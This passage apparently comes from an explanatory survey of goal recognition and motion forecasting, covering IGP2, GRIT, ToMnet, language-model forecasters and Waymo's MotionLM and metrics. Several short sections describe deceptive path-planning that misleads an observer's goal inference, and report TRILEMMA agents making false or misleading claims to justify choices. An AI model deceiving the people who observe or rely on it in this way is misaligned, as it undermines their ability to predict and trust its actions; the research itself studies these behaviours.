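In Ramírez and Geffner's method, the observer has to solve two planning problems for every possible goal, which can take a long time. In one of their tests, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. Given half the agent's actions, an optimal planner narrowed the list to about two words and always kept the right one, but it took 24 minutes on average. A faster planner took 53 seconds, which is still too long for a car at a junction, and it kept the right word only 54% of the time.

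### From a goal to a driving decision

*Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues, 2020) describes IGP2, a system from the British company Five AI and the University of Edinburgh. IGP2 makes the planning much shorter by using a few "macro actions" instead of individual movements of the wheel and pedals. "Exit right", for example, means following the lane to the turning, giving way and then turning right.

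For each nearby vehicle, IGP2 first lists possible goals, mainly the visible ends of the roads it could take. For each goal, it searches for the best sequence of macro actions from the vehicle's first observed position. It then searches again from the vehicle's current position and adds the path already driven to the start of the result. It scores both trajectories for time, smoothness, curvature and distance from the vehicle in front. The formula uses how much worse the second trajectory scores than the first, with β = 1. If the search finds no route to a goal, that goal gets a probability of zero.

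To forecast the vehicle's movements, IGP2 keeps up to two routes for each goal and gives more weight to the better one. It then chooses the ego vehicle's manoeuvre by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and tracks which first moves turn out well. Once a second, it runs 30 simulations. In each, it draws a goal and a route for every other vehicle according to their probabilities, tries a sequence of up to five macro actions for the ego vehicle, and penalises collisions. A goal with a probability of 20% should be drawn in about six of the 30 simulations, so an unlikely turn can still make the ego vehicle more cautious.

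Albrecht and colleagues tested the system in four simulated scenarios, with 100 variations of each. In the second, the ego vehicle wants to join a road on which another car has slowed and stopped at a junction. Stopping would make no sense if that car were going straight or turning left, so IGP2 infers that it wants to turn right and is waiting for oncoming traffic. The ego vehicle can therefore pull out in front of it. The alternatives in the test were a planner that expected other vehicles to hold their speed and lane, and one that always gave way until vehicles with priority had passed. The average driving times, in seconds, were:

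| Scenario | IGP2 | Constant speed | Always give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead moves over to take an exit | 5.97 | 6.04 | 6.01 |
| Joining a road while a car waits to turn | 7.24 | 9.80 | 12.89 |
| Entering a roundabout as a car leaves it | 8.54 | 10.49 | 10.90 |
| Merging into a queue at a traffic light | 10.83 | 12.83 | 16.78 |

A variant that considered only each vehicle's most likely goal and route was faster still in the last two scenarios, by 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. Albrecht and colleagues then tested both versions with another car that slowed as if to leave the roundabout or let the ego vehicle in, but suddenly accelerated and went straight on. The variant had collisions in 2–3% of these runs. The full system had none because it also considered less likely goals and routes.

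The simulation made the task easier for IGP2 in other ways. IGP2's designers assume that drivers choose from a fixed set of manoeuvres to reach a goal, and the simulated drivers chose from that same set. IGP2 also needs an estimate of each vehicle's current manoeuvre, which Albrecht and colleagues supplied with a simulated detector that always gave the true manoeuvre 90% probability. The driving times are good evidence that knowing other drivers' goals lets a car wait less, but much weaker evidence that IGP2 would recognise those goals on a real street.

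### Decision trees on real junctions

A year later, Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues (2021) ran a harder test in *GRIT*, using recordings of real traffic at three German junctions and a roundabout. They compared IGP2's inverse planning with neural networks and with their own new method, which learns from data how typical a vehicle's behaviour is of each goal.

GRIT keeps Bayes' rule but replaces the two planning problems with a decision tree, a short series of questions about nine features such as speed, lane and the distance to the vehicle in front. Each answer multiplies a goal's score by a known weight, so anyone can see why the score is high or low. For a car at a T-junction, the score for going straight on starts at 0.5. Being in the correct lane multiplies it by 1.97, and pointing to the left multiplies it by 0.30, which leaves 0.29 (the weights are rounded).

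Brewitt and colleagues took eleven evenly spaced snapshots of each drive and checked how often each method gave the true goal the highest probability. Every method that used the vehicle's motion became more accurate as more of its path was observed. A recurrent neural network was the most accurate overall. GRIT matched it at two of the junctions and was slightly less accurate at the third and at the roundabout. IGP2's inverse planning was less accurate than both, and too slow to run in real time. Its accuracy was lower partly because its planner sometimes found no route to the true goal, which then got a probability of zero. This happened in 1% of samples at the roundabout but 10% at one of the crossroads.

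These accuracy curves are less useful at a junction than they look, because an observer can't know what fraction of a drive she has seen until it is over.

Another advantage of the trees is that a computer can prove facts about them. Brewitt and colleagues translated the trees into logic and gave them to a solver, a program that searches for a combination of inputs that violates a stated property. If none exists, the property holds for every possible input. The researchers proved, for example, that the trees always give "left" as the most likely goal of a car in the left-turn lane at the T-junction.

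The equivalent claim for going straight on failed. The solver found a case in which GRIT gave a stationary car only a 20% chance of going straight, even though it was in the correct lane and pointed less than two degrees to the left. Brewitt and colleagues think the prediction is reasonable because the car's angle and speed suggest a left turn. That is debatable, since the car could have stopped because of a stationary vehicle 33 metres ahead. They did prove a weaker property, that GRIT always gives a car in this lane more than a 20% chance of going straight. Across all the sites, being in the correct lane never lowered a goal's score in 43 of 47 trees. In 44, an oncoming vehicle never made a stopped car look less likely to be waiting to cross its path.

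Such proofs guarantee that GRIT won't make certain absurd predictions. Testing can't guarantee that, but the proofs don't guarantee that drivers will behave as GRIT predicts. If cars in that lane go straight only one time in ten, the 20% bound still holds, but the forecast is badly calibrated.

GRIT also has a separate tree for each goal at each junction, so it can't be used at a junction where nobody has trained it. Its successor, OGRIT, shares one learned model across junctions. *Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* (2022) reports that the model worked at a junction in a dataset it hadn't trained on, and that it can handle missing information when something blocks the ego vehicle's view. IGP2 had filled such gaps by assuming that a vehicle drove efficiently while out of sight. In two of the simulated scenarios, it still recognised the goal after Albrecht and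 colleagues deleted an entire lane change from the observations.

Hidden objects are a different problem because they change which actions are efficient. A car may stop at a crossing that looks empty because its driver can see a cyclist whom the observer can't. *Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) introduced GOFI, a related system that infers the driver's goal and the possible hidden object together, so it can use another driver's braking as evidence about a part of the road it can't see. GOFI then uses both sets of probabilities to plan its own driving, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2022) explains.

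### When the true goal isn't on the list

If the car that slowed before the junction breaks down and stands still on a clear road for another 17 seconds, the extra cost rises to 20 seconds for going straight and 17.5 for turning right. The observer's list of possibilities doesn't include a breakdown, and the difference between the two costs is still 2.5 seconds, so the observer still puts the probability of a right turn at 84%.

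The scores before rescaling do show that something is wrong. Even the better one is now exp(−17.5), or about one in 40 million. *Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* suggests, as future work, declaring the goal "unknown" when every goal on the list scores badly. That seems right, although someone would have to choose the threshold. If it's too strict, the goal of a driver stuck in an ordinary queue would be labelled "unknown", and if it's too loose, the system would miss the breakdown. The ego vehicle would also need a cautious default, because "unknown" gives it no forecast.

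IGP2 can add goals as the situation changes. In the merging scenario, when the other car stops, the system adds "stopping here" to its list of the car's possible goals and treats the stop as an invitation to merge. That's usually sensible, but a driver who has stopped to read a message would look the same.

GRIT's results can't show how common unlisted goals are on real roads, because Brewitt and colleagues discarded every vehicle that didn't reach one of the goals they had marked. They had to do this for scoring, since those drives had no correct answer, but the accuracy figures therefore leave out drivers who parked or stopped partway.

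### When the agent isn't efficient

With a low β, the formula already allows for some inefficiency. This works if the driver's mistakes are random, but less well if she is efficiently pursuing something the observer hasn't thought of, such as saving fuel or keeping a child asleep.

Choosing the weights in the scoring rule is difficult even for experts. When Brewitt and colleagues adapted IGP2 to the German recordings, they weighted time to goal at 0 and heading at 1,000 at the three junctions, but used 0.01 and 10 at the roundabout. The use of seconds in the worked example is therefore a simplification. "Efficient" means efficient under a scoring rule that somebody tuned, and drivers may follow a different one. A self-driving car may be more consistent than a person, but outsiders don't know its scoring rule either.

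Drivers also act on what they can see. *Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* describes a driver who creeps forward because she can't see whether the oncoming lane is clear, while the ego vehicle can see that it is. OGRIT doesn't handle this case. Her caution looks like wasted time to the observer, which makes it seem to be evidence for the wrong goal.

One response is to estimate the agent's efficiency while watching it, as Yin, Lu and Mou (2025) do in *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics*. They assume that the probability of a move falls exponentially with α times the detour it adds on the way to the goal, where α has the same role as β. For a walker ten metres from her goal, a one-metre step towards it adds no detour, while a one-metre step directly away adds two metres. At α = 1, the step towards the goal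 is about seven times as likely as the step away. At α = 0.1, the two are almost equally likely. The method starts with a spread of possible values for α and narrows it as the agent moves. It also allows the agent to switch goals at any step.

Yin and colleagues compared four versions on 500 simulated trajectories, in a space with 45 possible goals. The agents changed goal every 30 to 100 steps, and their efficiency varied widely. The version that assumed a fixed goal and a fixed α gave the true goal an average probability of 0.17 and placed the agent in the right grid cell 33% of the time. Allowing the goal to change raised these figures to 0.31 and 55%, and estimating α as well raised them to 0.34 and 61%. Estimating α without allowing goal changes helped very little. Most of the benefit came from allowing goal changes, as it had in Baker and colleagues' mazes.

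The full method predicted the agent's position correctly much more often than it assigned high confidence to a goal. Several goals often lie in the same direction, and an observer doesn't have to choose between them to predict the next few steps.

Yin and colleagues also tested the method on recordings of real pedestrians, forecasting 4.8 seconds ahead. Depending on the location, its average error over the forecast was 0.34 to 0.46 metres, and its error at the end was 0.56 to 0.81 metres. Three learned motion forecasters did worse when Yin and colleagues averaged their errors over repeated forecasts, but when only their best guesses counted, two of them beat the method at every location but one. The comparison isn't quite even, because the method used everything a pedestrian had done so far, while the standard test gives the learned systems only 3.2 seconds of movement.

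Finally, they ran the method on a small drone and a four-legged robot, four times each, while a person changed the robot's goal during the run. The method tracked the changes and needed less than two milliseconds per step on average. None of the tests involved cars. The observer also has to supply a list of possible goals, and "unknown goals" in the title means that she doesn't know which of them is the true one or when it will change.

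### When the agent hides its goal

An agent that knows how an observer infers its goal can use the formula to mislead the observer. Masters and Sardiña (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, distinguish two ways to do this. The agent can "show the false" by taking a path that looks efficient for a goal it doesn't have, or "hide the real" by keeping to a path that fits several goals about equally well.

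In the junction example, suppose the driver wants to turn right but holds her speed until the last moment and then brakes hard. By holding her speed, she loses no time if she is going straight and, say, one second if she is turning right. With the same priors and β = 1, the observer now gives the right turn a probability of only 14%. If she had honestly shown her goal by slowing earlier, that probability would have been 84% and she would have lost half a second less.

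The deception can't last, because the driver eventually has to turn. Masters and Sardiña define the last deceptive point as the last place on a path where the observer is still misled, and they rank paths by how far along it comes. After that point, the true goal is the most probable one. For someone crossing the side road, it matters whether the car reaches that point before or after she steps off the kerb.

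Letting the goal change, as Yin and colleagues do, helps the observer recover quickly once the agent reveals its real goal. Lowering β protects her against being confidently wrong, but it also makes her slower to believe honest drivers. Neither gives her information that the agent has withheld. Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler (2024) say in *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks* that existing methods for planning deceptive paths assumed that the agent could see the whole environment and had a perfect model of it. They use machine learning to try to remove those limits, so observers shouldn't rely on deceptive agents having them.

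Most drivers have little reason to disguise a right turn, and the builders of a self-driving car have good reason to make one obvious. If the car slows earlier than it needs to, so that slowing would add 5 seconds to a trip straight ahead but only 1 second to a right turn, the inferred probability of a right turn rises from 84% to 96%. Slowing early takes another half second of the passenger's time and makes the car's goal much clearer to the people who have to predict it.

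## A neural network trained to predict other agents

To use inverse planning, an observer has to supply a list of possible goals and an assumption about how efficiently agents pursue them. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues at DeepMind and Google Brain tried to do without both in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018). They trained a neural network called ToMnet on the behaviour of many agents so that it could predict what a new agent would do from a short sample of its behaviour. Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean people's ability to represent what others want and believe.

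The agents moved around grids of 11 by 11 squares, with walls and coloured objects. At each step they could move in one of four directions or stay put. ToMnet's input included the whole grid and every move, but not the agents' policies or rewards.

### The three parts

The character network reads the agent's past episodes, each of which is one run through a grid. It turns each episode into a short list of numbers and adds the lists together to summarize what kind of agent this is. The mental-state network reads that summary and the current episode so far, and produces a second summary, of what the agent is doing now. For a car at a crossing, the first network would read last week's drives and the second would read the last two seconds of braking.

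The prediction network combines both summaries with the current state and makes three forecasts: the probability of each next action, the probability that the agent will eventually take each object, and a map of the squares it is likely to visit, weighted toward the near future.

During training, Rabinowitz and colleagues repeatedly picked an agent, gave ToMnet some of the agent's past behaviour, and used the network to predict what the agent would do in another grid. They then adjusted the network's weights so that its forecasts made the agent's real behaviour more probable. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the summaries change for each new agent, so ToMnet can adapt after a single episode. Rabinowitz and colleagues compare the weights to a prior over what agents in general tend to do, and the summaries to a posterior for the particular agent.

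### Random agents and the importance of the population

The first agents ignored their surroundings and chose each move at random, with fixed probabilities. In one population, nearly every agent had one move that it almost always made. In another, the probabilities were more even. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 agents from each population, then had each network predict a new agent's next move after seeing up to ten of its single moves. The predictions were close to those given by Bayes' rule.

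Those answers can be worked out by hand. If an agent has made the same move in all n observations, the probability that it will do so again is

(n + α) / (n + 5α)

Here α is 0.01 for the population of agents with favourite moves and 3 for the population of more even ones. Before any observations, the formula gives a move to the left a 20% chance in both populations. After one move to the left, the chance of another is 96% in the first population and 25% in the second. After five, it is 99% and 40%. One observation is almost enough in the first population because the observer already knows that agents there repeat themselves. "Fictitious play", a method from 1951 that Albrecht and Stone describe, uses only the frequencies of an agent's past moves, so after one move to the left it would predict another with certainty in either population.

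The same prior can make a ToMnet overconfident. If it were trained on the first population and tested on an agent from the second, it would assign about 96% probability to its predicted next move when it should assign 25%. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested ToMnets on agents from outside the training population, and the predictions were worse than for agents from within it.

Training on a mixture of both populations helped because ToMnet could then infer an agent's kind from its moves. If the two kinds are equally common, Bayes' rule gives a 79% chance that an agent has a favourite move when it makes the same move twice, but only a 5% chance when its two moves differ. But a mixture doesn't help with a kind of agent it doesn't include, just as Bayes' rule can't identify a goal that is missing from the observer's list.

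### Agents with goals

In the second set of experiments, each agent strongly preferred one of four objects and took the best route to it. Given one complete past episode, ToMnet predicted the agent's next action, the object it would take and the squares it would visit, and these predictions broadly matched what the agents did. In a harder version, ToMnet was given only single moves from up to ten past episodes. The more moves it was given, the higher the probability it assigned to the agent's true next action. Even with none, it did better than chance, since any agent in this population would move out of a corner or take the only object it could reach.

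Rabinowitz and colleagues then heavily penalized a fifth of the agents for walking, and these agents usually went to the nearest object. ToMnet could tell the two kinds of agent apart from one past episode. It predicted that an agent that had gone out of its way to reach an orange object would go for orange again from anywhere in a new grid, and that an agent that had taken the nearest object would do so again. ToMnet had learned from examples to make the kind of inference that inverse planning makes.

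The agents in the third set were themselves neural networks, trained by trial and error to reach a marked square and then a favourite object. Some were blind, some could see the 5 by 5 block of squares around them but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 120 agents and tested it on 120 others after showing it four past episodes of each. Each group of 120 contained only 30 distinct networks, because the researchers had made four agents from each network by relabelling the objects.

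They also trained versions of ToMnet without some of its parts. The percentages below are geometric averages calculated from the published scores. Guessing at random among five actions would score 20%. Lower is better for the error in forecasting objects.

| Version of ToMnet | Probability given to the true next action | Error in forecasting objects |
|---|---|---|
| Current state only | 33% | 0.36 |
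| With mental-state network | 38% | 0.30 |
| With character network | 42% | 0.16 |
| With both | 48% | 0.14 |
| With both, but another agent's character summary | 18% | 0.78 |

The agent's past improved the network's forecasts more than the current episode did, especially forecasts of which object the agent would take. When the network used the wrong agent's past, its forecasts were worse than with no past at all, and slightly worse than guessing. An auditor who relies on a car's record from before a software update may be making a similar mistake.

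When ToMnet's builders forced its character summaries to be more compact, the summaries separated the agents with sight but no memory into two groups the builders hadn't known about. One group explored the grid clockwise and the other anticlockwise.

### The false-belief test

In the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use with children, Sally leaves an object somewhere and someone moves it while she is away. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief will expect her to look where she left it.

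Rabinowitz and colleagues built a false-belief test for the grid. An agent sees its favourite object, then walks away to the marked square. When it arrives, the objects sometimes swap places. An agent with a 5 by 5 view can notice a swap only within two squares. ToMnet receives information about every swap, so it would often be wrong if its predictions ignored the agents' limited view. It correctly predicted that agents would head back to the object's old place when the swap was out of their sight, although swaps too far away for the agents to see still affected its predictions a little.

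After training on agents with different fields of view, ToMnet could use an agent's past behaviour to infer roughly how far it could see. It did this without a hand-written model of what each agent could see. This is a much simpler version of a problem that OGRIT can't handle, in which a driver's view is blocked.

The results were similar when ToMnet had never seen a swap during training, which Rabinowitz and colleagues found the most surprising result. They conclude that this ability can come simply from watching competent agents with limited views, and don't credit any special feature of the network. But ToMnet may have learned only that distant objects rarely affect an agent's next move, which would also explain the blurred boundary. Either way, ToMnet predicted behaviour that people would explain by a false belief, but the test doesn't show that it represented beliefs.

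To make ToMnet forecast the beliefs themselves, Rabinowitz and colleagues had to train it on the agents' own reports of where they thought the objects were. They acknowledge that observers in the real world don't have access to such reports. They also left for future work the case where the observer's own view is limited, as a pedestrian's normally is.

### Language models as forecasters

ToMnet's descendants include *ToMCAT* (2025), which uses the same three parts to predict teammates. Other researchers have turned to large language models, which have a broad prior from their training text. *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (2024) describes itself as the first empirical study of whether language models can model reinforcement learning agents from a record of the agents' behaviour. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse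 Planning* (2025), the language model proposes the hypotheses, so the observer no longer has to write the list of goals herself. The model also estimates how likely each action would be under each hypothesis, and the method updates the hypotheses' probabilities after every action.

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, use a language model to write short Python programs that would reproduce an agent's moves so far. Their method, ROTE, weighs the programs with Bayes' rule and runs the best ones to predict the next moves. It allows for some error, so one wrong prediction doesn't eliminate a program. For example, if there are six possible actions and ROTE assumes a 10% chance of error, each wrong prediction makes a program 45 times less likely relative to one that was right.

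Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on ten scripted agents in a grid world, on people acting out the same scripts, and on language-model agents doing chores in a simulated house. They compared it with a network trained to imitate the agents (in the grid world, one modelled on ToMnet), a language model asked directly for the next action, and AutoToM, which infers beliefs and goals by inverse planning. ROTE was the most accurate in all three settings, by as much as 50%. Its programs still worked when a scripted agent was moved to a new grid.

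The scripted agents were programs, which suited ROTE, but it also outperformed the other methods on people and language-model agents. In the house, ROTE only had to predict which of 19 tools an agent would use next. Jha and colleagues describe its accuracy in predicting human players as human-level, though people were still much better at predicting what players would do in some tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

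In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) studied agents that haggle in writing. They trained a forecaster on games between 13 language models, then tested it on 91 agents that students had built for a competition. Given 0 to 16 of a new agent's complete past games, the forecaster predicted whether the agent would accept the current offer and, in a separate task, what it would offer next.

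The method puts the state of the game, the offers and the conversation into a table, which a statistical model compares with earlier decisions. A small language model also reads the conversation, and the method adds that model's internal activations to the table as extra columns but ignores its answer. The scores below are for predicting acceptance after 16 past games. Each score is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen accepted offer above a randomly chosen refused one, so guessing would score 0.5.

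| Method | Bargaining over a sum | Negotiating a price |
|---|---|---|
| Language model asked directly | 0.770 | 0.785 |
| Table of game and text features | 0.791 | 0.803 |
| Table with internal activations (best version) | 0.831 | 0.852 |

Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash directly did worst, even though it was much larger than the language model that supplied the activations. Newer models may do better. In bargaining, its forecasts of the next offer were worse than always guessing the average. The full method's typical error on a $10,000 split was $473, compared with $552 without the activations. In price negotiations, the activations didn't clearly improve forecasts of the next offer.

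As with ToMnet, much of the accuracy came from training on a population of other agents. With no past games from the agent being predicted, one version of the method scored 0.808 in price negotiations, and 16 games raised that only to 0.852. The agent's own record mattered more in bargaining, where the best score rose from 0.666 to 0.831. However, the forecaster had trained on the same two kinds of game, which Shapira and colleagues note are simplified versions of real markets. The scores also measure ranking, so a badly calibrated forecaster could still score well.

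Scores also depend on what counts as a correct forecast. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026), household agents predict a partner's next action, often while the partner is still in the middle of one. The lenient rule accepts either the current action or the next one. If the partner is walking to a table to put down a cup, "walk to the table" counts as correct. The strict rule accepts only "put down the cup", which is what an observer who can already see the partner walking needs to know.

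An agent could also forecast its own actions. *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) trains agents to list their next few actions, using what they then do as the correct answer. These lists could help an observer, but she would have to check them against the agent's behaviour before relying on them.

### Does "intends" improve the forecast?

An observer who says that an agent intends to reach the orange object may only be naming a pattern she has already noticed. Dennett and Gimenez-Abalos et al. think that attributing goals also helps people predict what the agent will do.

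One of ToMnet's results supports them. When Rabinowitz and colleagues limited its summary of each agent's character to two numbers, the agents grouped by favourite object, although ToMnet was not given their rewards. This happened even when it was trained only to predict the next action. So information about an agent's goal helps to predict what it will do. The word "intends" does not help, though, since ToMnet's forecasts would have been the same if its builders had called the groups types 1 to 4.

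ROTE's victory over AutoToM doesn't show that goals are useless for prediction. Jha and colleagues argue that people often predict others from routines, and can predict that a pedestrian will cross without knowing where she is ultimately going. But some of their scripted agents had goals, such as finding all the green blocks, and a program can contain a goal. Forcing the programs into a rigid script made ROTE worse in the simulated house, where Jha and colleagues suspect that inverse planning might be more suitable. They also point out that if a belief is just a disposition to act in certain ways, inferring the program amounts to inferring the belief.

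*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that the beliefs of language-model agents are much less stable than those of people or animals. A change of context can easily alter them, and a model may treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. An observer who attributes a belief to a model in one conversation therefore can't safely assume that the model will still hold that belief in the next.

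Even if an agent's goal is stable, knowing it may not be enough to predict how the agent will act. In *TRILEMMA* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), AI agents divide up work in a simulated company. Two of them learn from private messages that their employee wants to avoid a colleague who has harassed her. In the main experiment, 135 of 140 agents built on open-weight models pursued that preference, so an observer who knew the goal could usually have predicted which task they would ask for. To predict whether they would reveal the reason, the observer would also have needed to know their instructions. The agents revealed it 71% of the time with no instruction about confidentiality, 29% with a moderate one and 1% with a strong one.

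Several researchers want stricter rules for such language. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) points out that deception requires an agent to mislead someone while privately representing the truth, and urges caution when experiments can't establish both. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) recommends defining such terms by observable criteria and avoiding talk of intent without evidence about the mechanism that causes the behaviour. Taraz and colleagues define deception by behaviour alone. By that standard, 107 of the 135 agents made false or misleading claims to defend their choice.

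Philosophers also disagree about whether language models have intentions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dispute between Montemayor, who argues that GPT-3 had no communicative intentions because it had no communicative goals, and Attah, who thinks that such models may have them in a weak sense. The overview warns against treating behaviour that looks intentional as evidence of real intentions.

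A forecaster can avoid that dispute by defining "intends to stop" as "will stop before the line within four seconds" and estimating the probability that it happens. Researchers could test whether attributing goals improves predictions by giving two otherwise identical forecasters the first half of the same logs, telling only one to infer a goal, and scoring both on the second half. The comparison between ROTE and AutoToM came close to this test, but those methods differ in much more than whether they use goals.

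## How self-driving cars forecast the traffic around them

A self-driving car has to repeatedly predict how everyone near it will move from what its sensors have just recorded, a task called motion forecasting. Engineers usually use a neural network that learns from recordings of many road users, much as ToMnet learned from many agents in a grid. Unlike inverse planning, this approach doesn't have to assume that drivers are efficient. The network outputs a handful of possible paths over the next few seconds, with a score for how likely each one is.

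### The Waymo Open Motion Dataset

Many researchers test their forecasters on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), at the robotaxi company Waymo and at Google Brain, introduced it in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*. It contains more than 100,000 scenes from six American cities, each 20 seconds long. The forecaster gets one second of a scene and has to predict the next eight. The data give the positions of vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists ten times a second, so the forecaster gets ten past positions and the current one for each road user, and the next eight seconds contain 80 more. It also gets a map of lanes, stop signs and crosswalks, and the state of the traffic lights.

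Most driving is easy to predict, so Ettinger and colleagues built their dataset by searching a far larger collection of driving data for merges, lane changes, unprotected turns and other encounters. They also favoured road users who didn't travel straight ahead at a steady speed. In the standard test, models forecast the movements of up to eight road users per scene. In the interactive test, they forecast two who are likely to affect each other. Assuming that every vehicle keeps its current velocity gives an average error of 11 metres over eight seconds. The same assumption gives an error of 1.6 metres for pedestrians, who cover less ground. Because the dataset favours harder cases, forecasters probably make larger errors on it than they would in ordinary traffic.

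The test is easier than real driving in one way, because its position data are more accurate than a moving car's. Waymo's software labelled the recordings afterwards, with more computing power than a car carries and with access to what happened next.

### Why six guesses flatter a forecaster

The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the forecast positions and the real ones:

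ADE = (1/T) × Σ distance between forecast and real position at step t

The sum runs over all T time steps. The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step alone.

For example, suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres a second, 15 metres from a crossing. It brakes, and after one, two and three seconds it has travelled 8, 13 and 15 metres. A forecast that assumes constant speed puts it at 10, 20 and 30 metres. The errors are 2, 7 and 15 metres, so the ADE is 8 metres and the FDE is 15 metres.

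Because the car might do several things, Waymo lets a forecaster submit up to six paths, each with a confidence score. The measures minADE and minFDE use only the path closest to what the car did. For example, a forecaster might submit five paths in which the car drives on, each with an ADE of about 8 metres and a confidence of 19%. In the sixth, with a confidence of 5%, the car reaches 8, 12 and then 14 metres, where it stops. The sixth path is nearly right, so minADE is 0.7 metres and minFDE is 1 metre. Both scores are excellent, even though the forecaster gave the car a 95% chance of driving through the crossing.

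A second forecaster that submits the same six paths but gives 95% confidence to stopping gets the same minADE and minFDE. Weighting each path's error by its confidence gives an average error of 7.6 metres for the first forecaster and 1.0 metres for the second. Ettinger and colleagues found that minADE "artificially improves" as a forecaster makes more guesses.

The miss rate has the same weakness. A forecaster misses when none of its predicted paths is close enough to the road user's real position. Three seconds ahead, a path has to be within 1 metre sideways and 2 metres along the direction of travel. Eight seconds ahead, the limits are 3 and 6 metres. These limits are smaller for slower road users and fall to half at walking pace. Six metres is enough to put a car on the wrong side of a crosswalk, so a forecast can count as a match and still be wrong about whether the car will have driven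 over the crosswalk, which a pedestrian needs to know.

Mean average precision (mAP) does take confidence into account. The scorer sorts all the forecasts from most to least confident. At each point down the list, it calculates what share of the forecasts so far are right (precision) and what share of the road users have had a right forecast (recall). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Only one path per road user can count as right, and the others count as false alarms. The scorer calculates average precision separately for eight kinds of movement, such as going straight, turning left and making a U-turn, then takes the mean so that rare movements count as much as common ones. A perfect score is 1. If the braking car were the only one in the test, the first forecaster would score 1/6, because it ranks five wrong paths above the right one, and the second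 would score 1.

### MotionLM

*MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023), also from Waymo, treats forecasting as a language problem. It predicts each road user's next movement from everyone's movements so far, just as a language model predicts the next word from the words so far.

A scene encoder first turns the map, the traffic lights and the recent tracks of road users into lists of numbers for the rest of the network to use. It does this once for each road user to be forecast, from that road user's viewpoint.

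MotionLM then represents movement as a fixed set of tokens. It divides time into half-second steps and distance into bins of about 28 centimetres. Each token specifies how the movement in the next step will differ from the last one. For a car travelling at 10 metres a second, which covers 5 metres per step, the "no change" token means another 5 metres. A token three bins lower means about 4.2 metres, so the car has slowed to 8.3 metres a second. Speeds change little in half a second, so 13 values are enough for each of the two directions on the map, which makes 13 × 13 = 169 tokens.

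To forecast eight seconds, the system takes 16 steps. At each step it calculates a probability for every token and draws one at random for each road user. Everyone's tokens then become part of the history for the next step:

P(all movements | scene) = Π over steps t, Π over road users n, of P(token of n at t | all tokens before t, scene)

In the forecast, road users move independently of each other within each time step. Seff and colleagues justify this by noting that a driver generally needs at least half a second to release the accelerator after the car in front brakes. The car behind can still respond to the braking at the next step.

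One pass through the 16 steps gives one possible future. MotionLM generates up to 512 futures with each of eight separately trained copies of the network, then groups similar ones into six joint forecasts, each with a probability estimated from the samples. One copy took 28 milliseconds to produce 32 futures for two road users, and 138 milliseconds to produce 256.

In training, the network always gets the true history and learns to give the true next token a high probability. When it forecasts, it builds on its own earlier predictions, so an early mistake can grow. Seff and colleagues acknowledge this problem but find that they still get good results.

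MotionLM ranked first on Waymo's interactive leaderboard, with an mAP of 0.218 against 0.205 for the previous best. Its miss rate was 41%, meaning that in 41% of cases none of its six joint forecasts was close enough to what both road users did. On the test that scores each road user separately, its miss rate was only 11%.

Its results also show how much extra guesses help. When a single copy of the network generated one future per scene, its average error was 1.98 metres. When the same network generated four, the error of the closest was 1.37 metres.

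### Two cars and one gap

When two cars approach a merge and their drivers are watching each other, one will go and the other will let it in. If each car is equally likely to go first, a forecaster that treats them separately will correctly give each a 50% chance of going first. But combining those forecasts as if they were independent gives a 25% chance that both go and collide, and a 25% chance that both wait, even though neither will happen. A joint forecast gives a 50% chance that the first car goes and the second waits, and a 50% chance of the reverse.

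Seff and colleagues tested this by training a version of MotionLM in which the road users couldn't react to each other. It predicted that two road users would collide in 4.0% of scenes, compared with 2.9% for the joint version, in which they could react. In one scene, the version without reactions predicted that a car would change lanes and get hit from behind, while the joint version predicted that the car in the next lane would slow down and let it in. Even 2.9% is presumably far higher than the collision rate of real drivers.

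A driver planning a merge also needs to predict how the other driver will respond if she pulls out. MotionLM can fix one road user's path and sample how others might respond to it. In one example, its most likely forecast had a pedestrian crossing the road. When Seff and colleagues fixed a car's path so that it turned, the model predicted that the pedestrian would wait.

Seff and colleagues also tried revealing the fixed road user's entire future from the start, which improved soft mAP (a version of mAP that doesn't penalise extra correct paths) by 8.2%, compared with only 3.7% when they revealed it one step at a time. But the higher-scoring forecasts could be dangerous. When a queue moves off, the car in front and the car behind both start moving, so a forecaster that sees the rear car's whole future learns that the front car moves whenever the rear one does. If a self-driving car used this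 forecaster to evaluate driving forward into the stationary car ahead, the forecaster would predict that the other car would get out of the way. Revealing the path step by step removes this particular error, although Seff and colleagues don't claim that their model learns cause and effect.

### More data and more computing power

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, studied how much Waymo's forecasters of this kind improve as they get bigger. They had 447,000 hours of driving data, nearly 800 times as much as the public dataset. They trained 84 models, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters. The models used five seconds of history to predict eleven seconds of motion for eight road users at once.

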